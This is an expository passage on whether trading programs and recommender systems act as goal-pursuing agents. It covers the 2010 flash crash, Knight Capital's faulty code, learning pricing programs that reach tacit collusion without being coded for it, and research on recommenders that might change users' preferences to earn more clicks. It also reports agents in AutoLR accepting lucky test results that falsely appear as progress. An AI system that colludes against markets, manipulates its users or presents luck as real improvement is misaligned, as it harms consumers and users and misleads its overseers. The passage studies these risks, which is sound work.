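An execution program breaks a large order into small ones. Its objective is to complete the sale without moving the price much, since a fund that tried to sell a million shares at once would drive down the price it received. The program monitors how much others are trading and which of its own orders have gone through. It sets the size and timing of each small order, and sometimes picks the exchange. One common rule is to sell a fixed percentage of the market's trading volume.

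A market-making program offers to buy and sell at the same time, and earns the difference between its two prices. It senses market prices and the number of shares it holds, and its objective is to earn that difference without being left with a large holding that might lose value. Suppose a share trades at about $20.00. The program sets its prices 2 cents either side of that, and lowers both by 1 cent for every 1,000 shares it holds. With no shares, it offers to buy at $19.98 and sell at $20.02. With 3,000 shares, it offers to buy at $19.95 and sell at $19.99, which attracts buyers and puts off sellers until the holding is gone. The program regulates its holding much as a thermostat regulates temperature.

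A learning program starts without a trading rule and develops one by reinforcement learning. It might sense recent prices and some private information, choose how much to buy or what price to charge, and aim for the highest total profit over time. These kinds can overlap, since a program whose job is execution can also learn its trading rule. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), for example, studies execution programs that learn by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) and trade against each other.

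### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote a joint staff report on the crash by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the report, a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on a day when markets were already volatile. (The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares.) The company used an execution program, which started at 2:32 p.m. in New York and was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

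The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold very little. They soon resold what they had bought, mostly to one another. The regulators reported that in 14 seconds near the end of the fall, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Few of the buyers meant to keep the contracts, but every resale counted as volume, and the sell program sold faster as volume rose.

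A rough calculation shows how strong this loop could be. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands five times within a minute. That adds five contracts to the volume, and the program sells 9% of that, or 0.45 of a contract, in the next minute. This leads it to sell another 0.2 in the minute after that, and so on. In total, the program sells about 1.8 contracts early for each one it would otherwise have sold. If each contract changed hands more than about eleven times, the loop would grow even if nothing else were traded, because each contract sold would lead the program to sell more than one other.

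By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders still waiting had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price stabilised and began to recover, but the disorder had spread to individual shares. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) repeat the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

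The cause is still in dispute. Fortune (2016) reports that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, contested the regulators' account. The US government later added a human suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, who practised "spoofing", which means placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply and demand. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and, in a settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash.

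Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's price manipulation that day caused the crash. They examined every order in the E-mini market, to the millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's fake ones had little or no relationship with later price movements. The regulators' explanation fitted the data better. But Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that some programs were monitoring those distant orders and reacted to them. They also found that reports of trades in a fund that tracks the same index began arriving later and later as the crash started. Prices began to recover soon after the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be labelled as late. The delay may have been a symptom of the rush or one of its causes.

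Another explanation concerns the links between markets. Traders normally buy the E-mini when it becomes cheap and sell the equivalent shares elsewhere, which spreads a large sale over many markets. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, present suggestive evidence that this trade broke down, leaving the seller to rely on buyers in one market. An INSEAD Knowledge article about their study says the cause is still not understood.

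If the regulators were broadly right, the harm came from the interaction between the sell program and other traders. The program had no bug and followed its instruction exactly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders, too, kept to their trading pattern of the previous three days. Those traders and the slower intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could only pass along the program's 75,000 contracts, not absorb them. The program got feedback from trading volume, which its own sales raised, but none from the price, which its owner would have cared about most. A person with the same order might well have stopped when the price collapsed, but the program had no rule for doing so.

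### Knight Capital

Knight's losses had a simpler cause, which the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes. Knight used an execution program called SMARS to divide customers' orders and send the pieces to exchanges. Its servers still held old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

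In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new service on the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When the service opened on 1 August, orders with the switch set to "yes" went to all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg without its counter.

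That server kept sending orders to the exchanges no matter how many had already been filled. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Another part of Knight's software had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS.

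People had chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges, according to the SEC (2013).

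This was a plain defect. Nobody had given SMARS an objective that called for buying the same shares thousands of times, and the orders would have been just as wrong in a market with no other programs. The missing counter was also the program's main source of feedback, because SMARS used it to factor completed trades into the decision to send more orders. A working SMARS has a fair claim to be an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, but the faulty server had a much weaker one because it didn't respond to the results of its orders. As with MCAS, the program did the most damage after it lost the feedback that was supposed to stop it.

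### Orderly markets and random traders

Whether a market crashes or stays orderly is not a reliable guide to the goals of the programs trading in it, or to how well they pursue those goals. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) showed why an orderly market is weak evidence by comparing human traders with programs that made bids and offers at random.

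Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers. Each buyer was given a value for a unit of an unnamed good, and each seller was given the cost of supplying one. A trade took place whenever a bid met or passed an offer. The human traders were business students. The programs picked whole-number prices from 1 to 200, with no memory or strategy. Some programs could name any price in that range, while others could not name a price at which they would make a loss.

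Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the total gain from trade divided by the largest gain possible. If two buyers value the good at 100 and 70, and two sellers can supply it for 40 and 90, the best result is a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller, for a gain of 60. If the buyer at 70 gets the cheap unit and the buyer at 100 gets the expensive one, the gains are 30 and 10, so efficiency is 40/60, or 67%. Across five markets with different supply and demand, the restricted random programs reached close to 99%, about the same as the students. The unrestricted ones reached about 90% at best.

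The restriction has such a large effect because it ensures that no trade produces a loss. Buyers who value the good highly can also choose from a wider range of bids, so they tend to bid higher and trade sooner. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of such a market comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motivation or intelligence.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, think this gives the market too much credit. Gode and Sunder describe the restriction as a budget that the market enforces. But whoever runs a real market can't know what the good is worth to a buyer, and has no reason to stop anyone from overpaying. Traders themselves refuse to trade at a loss, and the programs without this restriction did worse. Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that prices settled near their theoretical level. In a typical trading period,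 the standard deviation of prices was 8.5 with random programs and 1.7 with people. It was also 1.7 with a program that formed simple beliefs about which offers others would accept.

They are right about the restriction, so a nearly efficient market shows only that the traders mostly avoid losses, which takes one line of code, and not that they plan, learn or have any strategy. Stable prices are better evidence of learning, although the learning can be very simple. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) similarly distinguishes market outcomes that depend on the traders' intelligence from those that do not.

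The result also depends on the random traders making mistakes independently of each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that learning programs with similar training data, or the same underlying model, may all make the same mistake, and a market that works with random traders may not work when that happens.

### How a trading program learns

Most of the research on trading algorithms that learn uses Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action it could take. Each entry, $Q(s,x)$, is an estimate of the total future profit from taking action $x$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later profits counting a little less than earlier ones.

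A program that knew exactly how the market worked could calculate these values in advance. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, write the problem that each of their trading programs faces as

$$V_i(s)=\max_{x_i}\Big\{E[u_i\mid s,x_i]+\rho\,E[V_i(s')\mid s,x_i]\Big\}.$$

The value of being in state $s$ is the best available sum of two things, the profit $u_i$ expected now and the expected value of the next state, $s'$, reduced by a discount factor $\rho$. A Q-learning program doesn't know how the market works, so it estimates the values from experience. After each action it observes its profit $u$ and the new state, and adjusts one entry of its table:

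$$Q(s,x)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x)+\alpha\Big[u+\rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\Big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how much one experience changes the estimate. Suppose that the old estimate is 50, the profit is 4, the best entry for the new state is 60, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.95. The new experience gives a value of $4+0.95\times 60=61$, so the program moves its estimate a tenth of the way from 50 to 61, to 51.1. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random in case it has underrated another action. It does this less often over time.

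### Programs that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. In the main version, two firms each chose from 15 possible prices. The state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each program had 225 states and 15 actions, or 3,375 entries to learn. The programs could not communicate, and their code contained nothing about cooperation.

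The experiment measured profit on a scale from competition to monopoly:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{average profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}}.$$

"Competitive" here means that each firm charges its most profitable price given the other's price in that round. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and each firm earned 0.223 per round. Acting as a single monopoly, the two would have charged about 1.92 and earned 0.337 each. The programs typically reached a $\Delta$ between 70% and 90%, or a profit of roughly 0.30 to 0.33 each per round.

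High prices could mean that the programs had learned to cooperate or that they had failed to learn to compete. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues overrode one trained program for a single round and made it undercut the other. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both prices then rose over several rounds to about their original levels. This response generally made undercutting unprofitable, which is how a cartel would discourage its members from cheating.

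Forcing a price cut resembles the causal test by Kenton and colleagues, but it doesn't show whether the program would adapt. The trained program punished the cut because its table already contained a response to that state, much as a thermostat already has a response to "too cold". Whether it would change the table if punishment stopped working depends on whether learning is still switched on. The forced cut does show that the high prices depend on a policy of punishing price cuts, which no programmer wrote.

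Later work has repeated the check with neural networks in place of tables. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* found that a learning program lowered its price after a rival's cut and generally raised it after a rival's increase.

### From shops to securities

Dou and colleagues studied the same question in a simulated financial market. Their programs act as informed speculators, who know something about an asset's true value and trade on it repeatedly. The more they buy, the closer the price rises to that value and the less profit is left.

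A simplified example shows what speculators can gain by trading less. An asset is worth $110, and its price is $100 plus $1 for every thousand shares that two speculators buy in total.

| What the two buy (thousands of shares) | Price | Profits (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33 each, the competitive result | $106.67 | 11.1 each |
| 2.5 each, the best joint result | $105.00 | 12.5 each |
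| 3.75 and 2.5, if one breaks ranks | $106.25 | 14.1 and 9.4 |

Two traders earn more if both limit their buying, but each could earn still more by buying more while the other holds back. When both hold back, the price also stays further from the true value, so everyone else learns less from it. Dou and colleagues found that their programs reached profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent", and that this made the market less efficient.

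The programs reached this result in two ways. In one, they hold back as long as the price looks normal, and trade aggressively for a while if it moves as though somebody had bought too much. This is a threat like the one in the pricing experiment, except that the programs can observe only the price, not each other's orders. It therefore works only if there is little random trading to obscure the signal and many of the other investors largely ignore information.

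Under other conditions, the same high profits came from a flaw in learning, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose random trading moves the price by $4 in either direction. The profit on 2,500 shares then swings by $10,000 and the profit on 3,750 by $15,000, so a program is more likely to have a very bad early experience with the larger order. A program corrects its view of an action it overrates because it keeps taking that action, but it stops taking an action it underrates and may never discover the mistake. Programs are most likely to drop the larger orders this way, and since they all learn in the same way, they become cautious together. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* calls this second route to high profits "artificial stupidity" and notes that it persists even in efficient markets.

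The second route matters for judging agency because an observer who saw only the profits might credit both groups of programs with a clever joint strategy, although one group had merely given up too early on better orders. High profits are no better evidence of skilled goal pursuit than Gode and Sunder's efficient markets were. To tell the two groups apart, an observer has to examine the policy or force a change like the one in the pricing experiment.

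### Would this happen in a real market?

One doubt is whether such programs could learn fast enough in real markets. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years, and no shop's market stays the same for that long. At one a minute, they would take just under a year, so the objection is weaker for securities, whose prices change more often. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then be learning to deal with simulated rivals, not real ones. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites a 2026 study by Frick in which programs using a more modern learning method reached prices above the competitive level much sooner than programs using standard Q-learning.

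The markets in these experiments are also very simple. Two identical programs face steady demand, or a handful of speculators trade one asset under fixed rules. Researchers have since found high prices with several other learning methods and in richer simulated markets, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one set-up. In some of those markets, prices rose and fell in cycles instead of settling. But these are still simulations, and Dou and colleagues found that the threat-based kind of collusion disappears when conditions change. Their experiments show that learning programs can collude, but not how often the programs of real trading firms do.

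Some critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in Dou and colleagues' paper. Brown argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and the abstract of Dou and colleagues' paper rules out any agreement or intent.

Brown has a point about ordinary English, and in law the difference can decide a case. But economists have long used "tacit collusion" to mean high prices that firms maintain by threatening to retaliate, whether or not the firms have talked. The programs in the pricing experiment fit that usage, and so do the speculators that respond to suspicious prices. The over-pruning programs do not fit it well, because none of them deters the others. Calling both results collusion hides this difference, which is the most important one here. On intent, Singapore's courts looked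 to the programmer's state of mind in a dispute over contracts that trading programs had made.

### The three questions for trading programs

| System | Do its actions change what it senses? | How much does it settle while running? | Does it change its policy when its actions have new effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution program | Yes, through volume and completed orders | Little: the size and timing of orders, by a fixed rule | No |
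| Market-making program | Yes, through its own stock and the market price | Little: two prices, usually by formula | No, unless its owners retune it |
| Learning program, during training | Yes | A lot: the strategy itself, within a fixed set of actions | Yes, though often slowly |
| Learning program, after training | Yes | Little: it follows the policy it has learned | No |

In a panic, lower prices can frighten buyers away instead of attracting them. The market-making program with 3,000 shares too many would then lower its quotes, fail to sell, perhaps buy more shares from people trying to get out, and lower its quotes again, like the thermostat whose heater cools the room. The execution program from 2010 would not respond to the price at all. A program that was still learning would eventually adapt once price cuts stopped working, but this could take thousands of rounds, and the E-mini's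 steepest fall lasted less than five minutes.

In Kirilenko and colleagues' second-by-second data, the relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' holdings was the same during the crash as before it, which is what fixed policies would produce. The relationship changed among the slower intermediaries, whom the study calls market makers. Some of them could have adapted, a person could have stepped in, or the unusual market could have triggered a rarely used part of a fixed rule. The trading records do not show which happened.

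## Is a recommender system a predictor or a pursuer of goals?

A recommender system selects and orders items for a user, such as videos, products or news stories. Like the trading programs in simulated markets, many recommenders learn their policies from results, but they learn from real people using the product. Engineers often describe the central component as a predictor, because it estimates how likely someone is to click on an item or watch it. Others describe the product as an agent that acts on people to win clicks. "Predictor" fits the trained model, while "agent" fits the system around it, which uses the model's predictions to choose what people see, records how they respond, and trains the next model on that record.

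### One request from start to finish

Pinterest is a site where people save images, called Pins, to themed boards. Suppose a user who has been saving pictures of kitchens opens the app. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, describe the system behind the company's home feed, which works roughly like this:

1. The system retrieves about 2,000 candidate Pins. Recommenders usually do this with a fast model, because the more careful model in the next step would be too slow to examine the whole catalogue.
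2. A ranking model predicts how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways, such as clicking on it or saving it.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and sorts the candidates by their totals.
4. It shows the user the top of the list.
5. It logs what it showed and what the user did.
6. The company regularly retrains the ranking model on newer logs.

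If $h_i(s,x)$ is the prediction for response $i$ to Pin $x$ in situation $s$, and $w_i$ is the weight on that response, the total is

$$u(s,x)=\sum_i w_i\,h_i(s,x).$$

Suppose the model predicts a 4% chance that a user will save a picture of kitchen tiles and a 10% chance that they will click on it. For a picture of a celebrity's kitchen, it predicts 1% and 20%. If a save counts five times as much as a click, the tiles score higher, by 0.30 to 0.25. If it counts only twice as much, the celebrity's kitchen scores higher, by 0.22 to 0.18. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the system's preference for one picture over the other comes from the weights.

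The ranking model by itself is trained to make accurate predictions, so correctly predicting that nobody will click counts as much as correctly predicting a click. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains a similar distinction within reinforcement learning, where "prediction" means estimating how much reward a given policy will bring, and "control" means finding the policy that brings the most.

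When a recommender sorts items by its predictions, those predictions control what users see. If a click is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the expected reward from showing a Pin is the probability of a click. Ranking by predicted clicks is then the same calculation as choosing whatever has the highest expected reward. Someone watching a ranker whose parameters never change could not tell whether it was predicting clicks or pursuing them, just as nobody watching the thermostat could tell whether it was following a fixed rule or pursuing the matching goal.

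### Three designs, three different choices

Recommenders differ in which consequences they count. A one-step predictor ranks items by the response it expects right away. A bandit (named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit) also tries items it knows little about, because the results will improve its later choices. A reinforcement learner counts what the user does afterwards as well. Its objective is the discounted return,

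$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, does the same job as the trading programs' $\rho$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as one now. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the present counts.

In this made-up example, a site is about to show someone two videos in a row, and the reward is minutes watched. The bandit uses a common kind of rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, here $6/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the site has shown the video.

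| First video | Times shown before | Expected minutes now | Expected minutes from the second video | Bandit's score | Two-step return with $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 10,000 | 6 | 2 | 6.06 | 7.8 |
| Documentary, part one | 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 5.06 | 12.2 |
| New cooking video | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.00 | 7.6 |

The predictor shows the prank clip, the bandit shows the cooking video, and the reinforcement learner shows the documentary. The cooking video's bonus shrinks with repeated showings, so if the video keeps averaging 4 minutes, the bandit goes back to the prank clip by the ninth showing. The reinforcement learner chooses the documentary over the clip whenever $\gamma$ is more than one sixth.

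The bandit gives up minutes now for information that will improve its later choices, but it assumes that its current choice has no effect on the situation it will face next. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats bandits as the special case of reinforcement learning in which every sequence is one step long.

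Pinterest uses a bandit of this kind to choose weights rather than Pins. For each request, it picks one of 49 pairs of weights for saves and views of related Pins. Zhou and colleagues trained it on traffic for which the system had picked the pairs at random. They set $\gamma$ to zero, reasoning that the choice affects only the current request. This is a simplification, because what a user saves today becomes part of the history that the system uses tomorrow. The objective doesn't account for this feedback across visits. In a live test, the bandit increased successful sessions (visits with at least one meaningful action, such as a save) by 0.13%.

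### YouTube's live experiments

Google researchers had already deployed a reinforcement learner at YouTube. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained to pick from millions of videos. REINFORCE makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. A video the user ignored brought no reward, and the reward for a successful recommendation included what the user did over the next 4 to 10 hours.

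The policy had to learn from logs that older versions and other recommenders had produced, which can badly skew what it learns. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old policy showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner that ignores this bias ends up choosing each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old policy showed it, so the best and worst items each get about 4.5% of the recommendations. The correction gives more weight to examples of items that the old policy rarely showed and the new one favours. With it, the learner settled on the best item.

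The team then tested several changes on live users, one after another:

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Train on data that includes some randomised recommendations | +0.07% | – |
| Correct for the old policies' choices | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjust the correction for showing several videos at once | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The last change had the largest effect on watch time because the ordinary correction optimized for the single best video, although a page has room for many. The rows can't be added up because the team measured each change against a different version of the system.

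These experiments are also weak evidence that counting later behaviour works better than counting the next click. In each one, the old and new versions had the same reward, so the results measure how well a reinforcement learner could learn from biased logs. The policy also had limited influence, because it was one of many programs that nominated videos, and a separate ranking model selected which of them people saw.

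### Later behaviour at Pinterest, clicks at Taobao

Pinterest has since tested the value of later behaviour more directly. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) wanted a ranker that would bring people back to the site. Return visits are rare and hard to attribute to a particular Pin, so the team looked for behaviour within a visit that predicted a return. Saving Pins and exploring a subject in depth predicted one, but skimming many subjects often did not. The team then trained the ranker to predict the behaviour linked to return visits as well as the user's immediate response.

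For one of these signals, the value of a Pin is a discounted sum of the saves, downloads and similar actions that follow it in the same visit. This sum has the same form as the return. In live tests on the home feed, rewarding later downloads and screenshots increased successful sessions by 0.36% and time in the app by 0.10%. The company extended the approach to search, related Pins and notifications, where the main measure for each rose by 0.14% to 0.25%. These three tests, unlike YouTube's, compared a ranker that counted later behaviour with one that counted only immediate responses.

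Matveev and colleagues, at the Russian company VK, trained a music recommender on whole listening sessions, with a discount factor of 0.9. It scored better on estimated reward per session than models trained to predict the next track. But they tested it on a public dataset and had to estimate how listeners would have responded to tracks they hadn't been played.

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, uses a language model to write the search suggestions that people see before they type anything. Xu, Geng and colleagues (*AIGQ*, 2026) trained the model by reinforcement learning. Part of its reward is the probability of a click, as estimated by the site's own click model. The site retrains the click model every day on the latest logs, then trains the language model further against the updated version. In a ten-day live test, these daily updates raised the click-through rate. In a separate thirty-day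 test of the whole system, orders attributed to the suggestions were 10.3% higher.

The name of the training method is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead a recommender optimizes. Pinterest's ranker is trained by ordinary prediction, but it gives weight to what people do later in their visit. Taobao's model uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on the suggestions themselves and on whether people are likely to click on them now. Matveev and colleagues similarly argue that some other recommenders that use reinforcement learning learn to match the ranking model rather than to increase long-term reward.

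### An agent whose reward depends on the user

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) makes the most direct argument that recommenders are agents. It defines an intelligent software agent as any program that one can describe as having a model of its environment, using the model to choose actions that achieve its goals, and gathering information to update the model. In the cases it discusses, the environment includes a person, and the program gets its reward only if that person takes some action, such as clicking a link or buying a product.

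Burr and colleagues describe the interaction between program and user as a repeating cycle. The program chooses what to offer, and the user's response determines how valuable that choice was. The response also reveals something about what the user knows and likes, and the program learns from it before choosing again. Burr and colleagues argue that such programs are agents because they make decisions according to preferences and a representation of the environment, but take no position on whether the programs are moral agents.

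In reinforcement learning, a reward is only the number that training increases, so clicks can be a recommender's reward even though the company benefits from them and the program does not. The phrase "can be described as" is a bigger problem than who benefits, because it covers a great many systems, as it did in Russell and Norvig's definition. The requirement to update the model excludes more systems, including rankers with fixed parameters, so Burr and colleagues' argument works for a recommender that keeps learning but not for the trained model alone.

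Bent's stricter requirements would exclude most recommenders, even those that learn. A typical feed meets the memory requirement because it keeps each user's history between visits. But Bent also requires an agent to have goals that adapt to its environment, rather than fixed optimisation targets, and to pursue them by planning several steps ahead. A system that sorts Pins by a weighted total meets neither requirement. YouTube's recommender was trained to take later rewards into account, but when a user arrived it only picked videos that had a high probability under its learned policy. Matveev and colleagues' music recommender comes closer, because one version simulates how a listener would respond to each candidate track and the tracks after it, then plays the candidate with the best predicted return. This is a limited form of planning, and the system's target is still fixed.

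### The retraining loop as the candidate

A ranker with fixed parameters fails Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because its policy stays the same when its actions begin to have different effects. Suppose an update to Pinterest makes every tap on a recipe open a full-screen advertisement, and people who see it tend to leave. The ranker still scores recipes highly because people used to tap on them and stay. It may show a user fewer recipes as that user's history changes, but it follows the same rule as before, just as a thermostat does when the room gets warmer.

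A ranker together with its retraining loop might pass the test, depending on which user actions it counts. If it counts only taps, its new logs will show people still tapping on recipes, at least until they learn to avoid them, and retraining will keep the old policy. If it also counts later saves, the logs will show visits ending early, and the next version will probably move recipes down the page.

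The loop also needs data about the alternatives. Once a ranker stops showing an item, it gets no more data about it and may never detect that people now like it. The cautious trading programs had the same problem with large orders. Some randomness in what people see, as in YouTube's experiments, helps prevent this.

Xu and colleagues write Taobao's daily cycle as

$$\phi_{T+1}\leftarrow \text{Train}(\phi_T,\mathcal D_T),\qquad \pi_{T+1}\leftarrow \text{RL}\big(\pi_T,\,r^{\phi_{T+1}}\big).$$

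Each day, the click model learns from that day's logs, and the policy then learns from the rewards that the updated click model supplies. The ten-day test is fairly close to a causal test in a working product, because it compared a policy that kept learning with one that did not while shoppers' interests drifted. But nobody deliberately changed the effect of a suggestion, so some of the learning policy's gain may have come simply from more training.

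Counting the retraining loop as part of the system is more reasonable than counting the plumber as part of the rock, because the loop is software that runs as part of the product. But people still make the slower changes:

| What changes | How often | Who or what changes it |
|---|---|---|
| The list on the screen | At every request | The ranking system |
| Taobao's click model and suggestion writer | Daily | Automatic training |
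| The weights on different responses, when tuned by hand | Often over weeks or months | Engineers and managers, after experiments |
| The behaviour that counts as a reward | When a team proposes and tests a new signal | Engineers and managers |

One of Pinterest's experiments shows why the last row matters, because the training loop could adapt how it pursued the reward but only people could recognize that the reward was wrong. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for Pins that people opened and closed within a second. The home feed's results improved, but over a longer period the less frequent users became less engaged and less likely to return. The training loop could not have corrected this, because it was training the ranker to avoid the penalty. Engineers noticed the trend, found that a quick glance meant something different for these users, and cut the threshold for them to half a second.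 The revised version increased successful sessions by 0.16%, without the earlier harm.

### Recommenders built on language models

Language models make it harder to tell a recommender from an agent, partly because they expand what the system can offer. Taobao's suggestion generator composes phrases instead of choosing them from a list, and 79% of the queries it contributed came from no other part of the system. But using a language model does not necessarily make a recommender adapt faster. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent built on a very small language model that has run for three months on Taobao's marketing pages, which reach more than ten million people a day. The company retrains the agent's policy once a week, so the policy is as fixed as an ordinary ranker between updates.

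A bigger change comes when the user can state a goal. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a Mickey Mouse birthday party. The recommender asks about colours and dietary needs, learns that the food must be gluten-free, and assembles a cake, decorations and party favours that go together. When the user asks for a larger cake and some balloons, it revises the plan. This system observes, plans, calls software tools and checks the result, whereas an ordinary recommender scores a list once. It is a language-model agent doing a recommender's job, and it would probably meet Bent's requirements.

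Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo compared teams of language-model agents with a single call to a model for predicting a shopper's next purchase. The single call offered the better balance of quality and cost for typical shoppers, while the teams were useful mainly for people with very varied histories.

Language models are also beginning to do some of the work in the slowest rows of the table. *AutoLR* (2026) describes agents that propose changes to an industrial recommender, debate them, write the code and test it on past data. The agents completed 1,586 of these tests, but people still controlled which changes went to live users. The system sometimes accepted a change because of a lucky result and then used it as the baseline for later tests, which could create a false appearance of progress. If such agents also controlled the live tests, the loop could revise much more of itself.

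### The three questions for recommender systems

| Design | Do its actions change what it senses? | How much does it settle while running? | Does it change its policy when its actions have new effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step predictor, with fixed parameters | Yes, through users' responses | Which items to show and in what order, by a fixed score | No |
| Bandit | Yes | The same, and which uncertain items to try | Yes, if it updates its estimates as it runs; Pinterest's learned from stored logs |
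| Reinforcement learner, between rounds of training | Yes, and its objective counts some of the later effects | Which items to show, by a learned policy | No |
| Any of these with automatic retraining | Yes | The policy as well, within a fixed objective | Often, if the logs and the reward capture the change |
| Language-model agent that plans with the user | Yes, including answers to its own questions | Potentially the whole method, such as what to ask and which tools to use | Possibly within a conversation; otherwise only through retraining |

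The first three designs have an unusual kind of discretion. They can choose among millions of items, and nobody has specified the right list for each user, but they can only select and order items. The Remote Agent had far fewer options at any moment, but it could combine them into plans.

All five get their feedback through a person. Feedback of this kind left the status of the mail icon xbiff in doubt. The case for counting such feedback is stronger here, because the system records each response automatically and people can respond only to what it has shown them. A recommender therefore shapes its own future data even if it never changes anyone's tastes.

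## Do recommender systems steer their users toward an objective?

A recommender can increase its reward by learning what people like, and it might also do so by changing what they like. Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook chapter on intelligent agents, raised this worry in *Human Compatible* (2019). Kasirzadeh and Evans explain in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023) that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might choose items partly for their long-term influence on the user. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, moving people toward the easier ones would bring more clicks.

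If a recommender changed people's opinions because the change would bring more clicks later, the change would be a means to its objective. That would be much better evidence of agency than influence alone, since the weather and the order of dishes on a menu also influence people without pursuing anything.

The hypothesis is true only if a system benefits from changing people, a learning system can learn to do so, and the systems on real platforms actually do it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes these conditions in terms of an incentive, which is "present" if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually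 behaves that way.

### How changing opinions could pay

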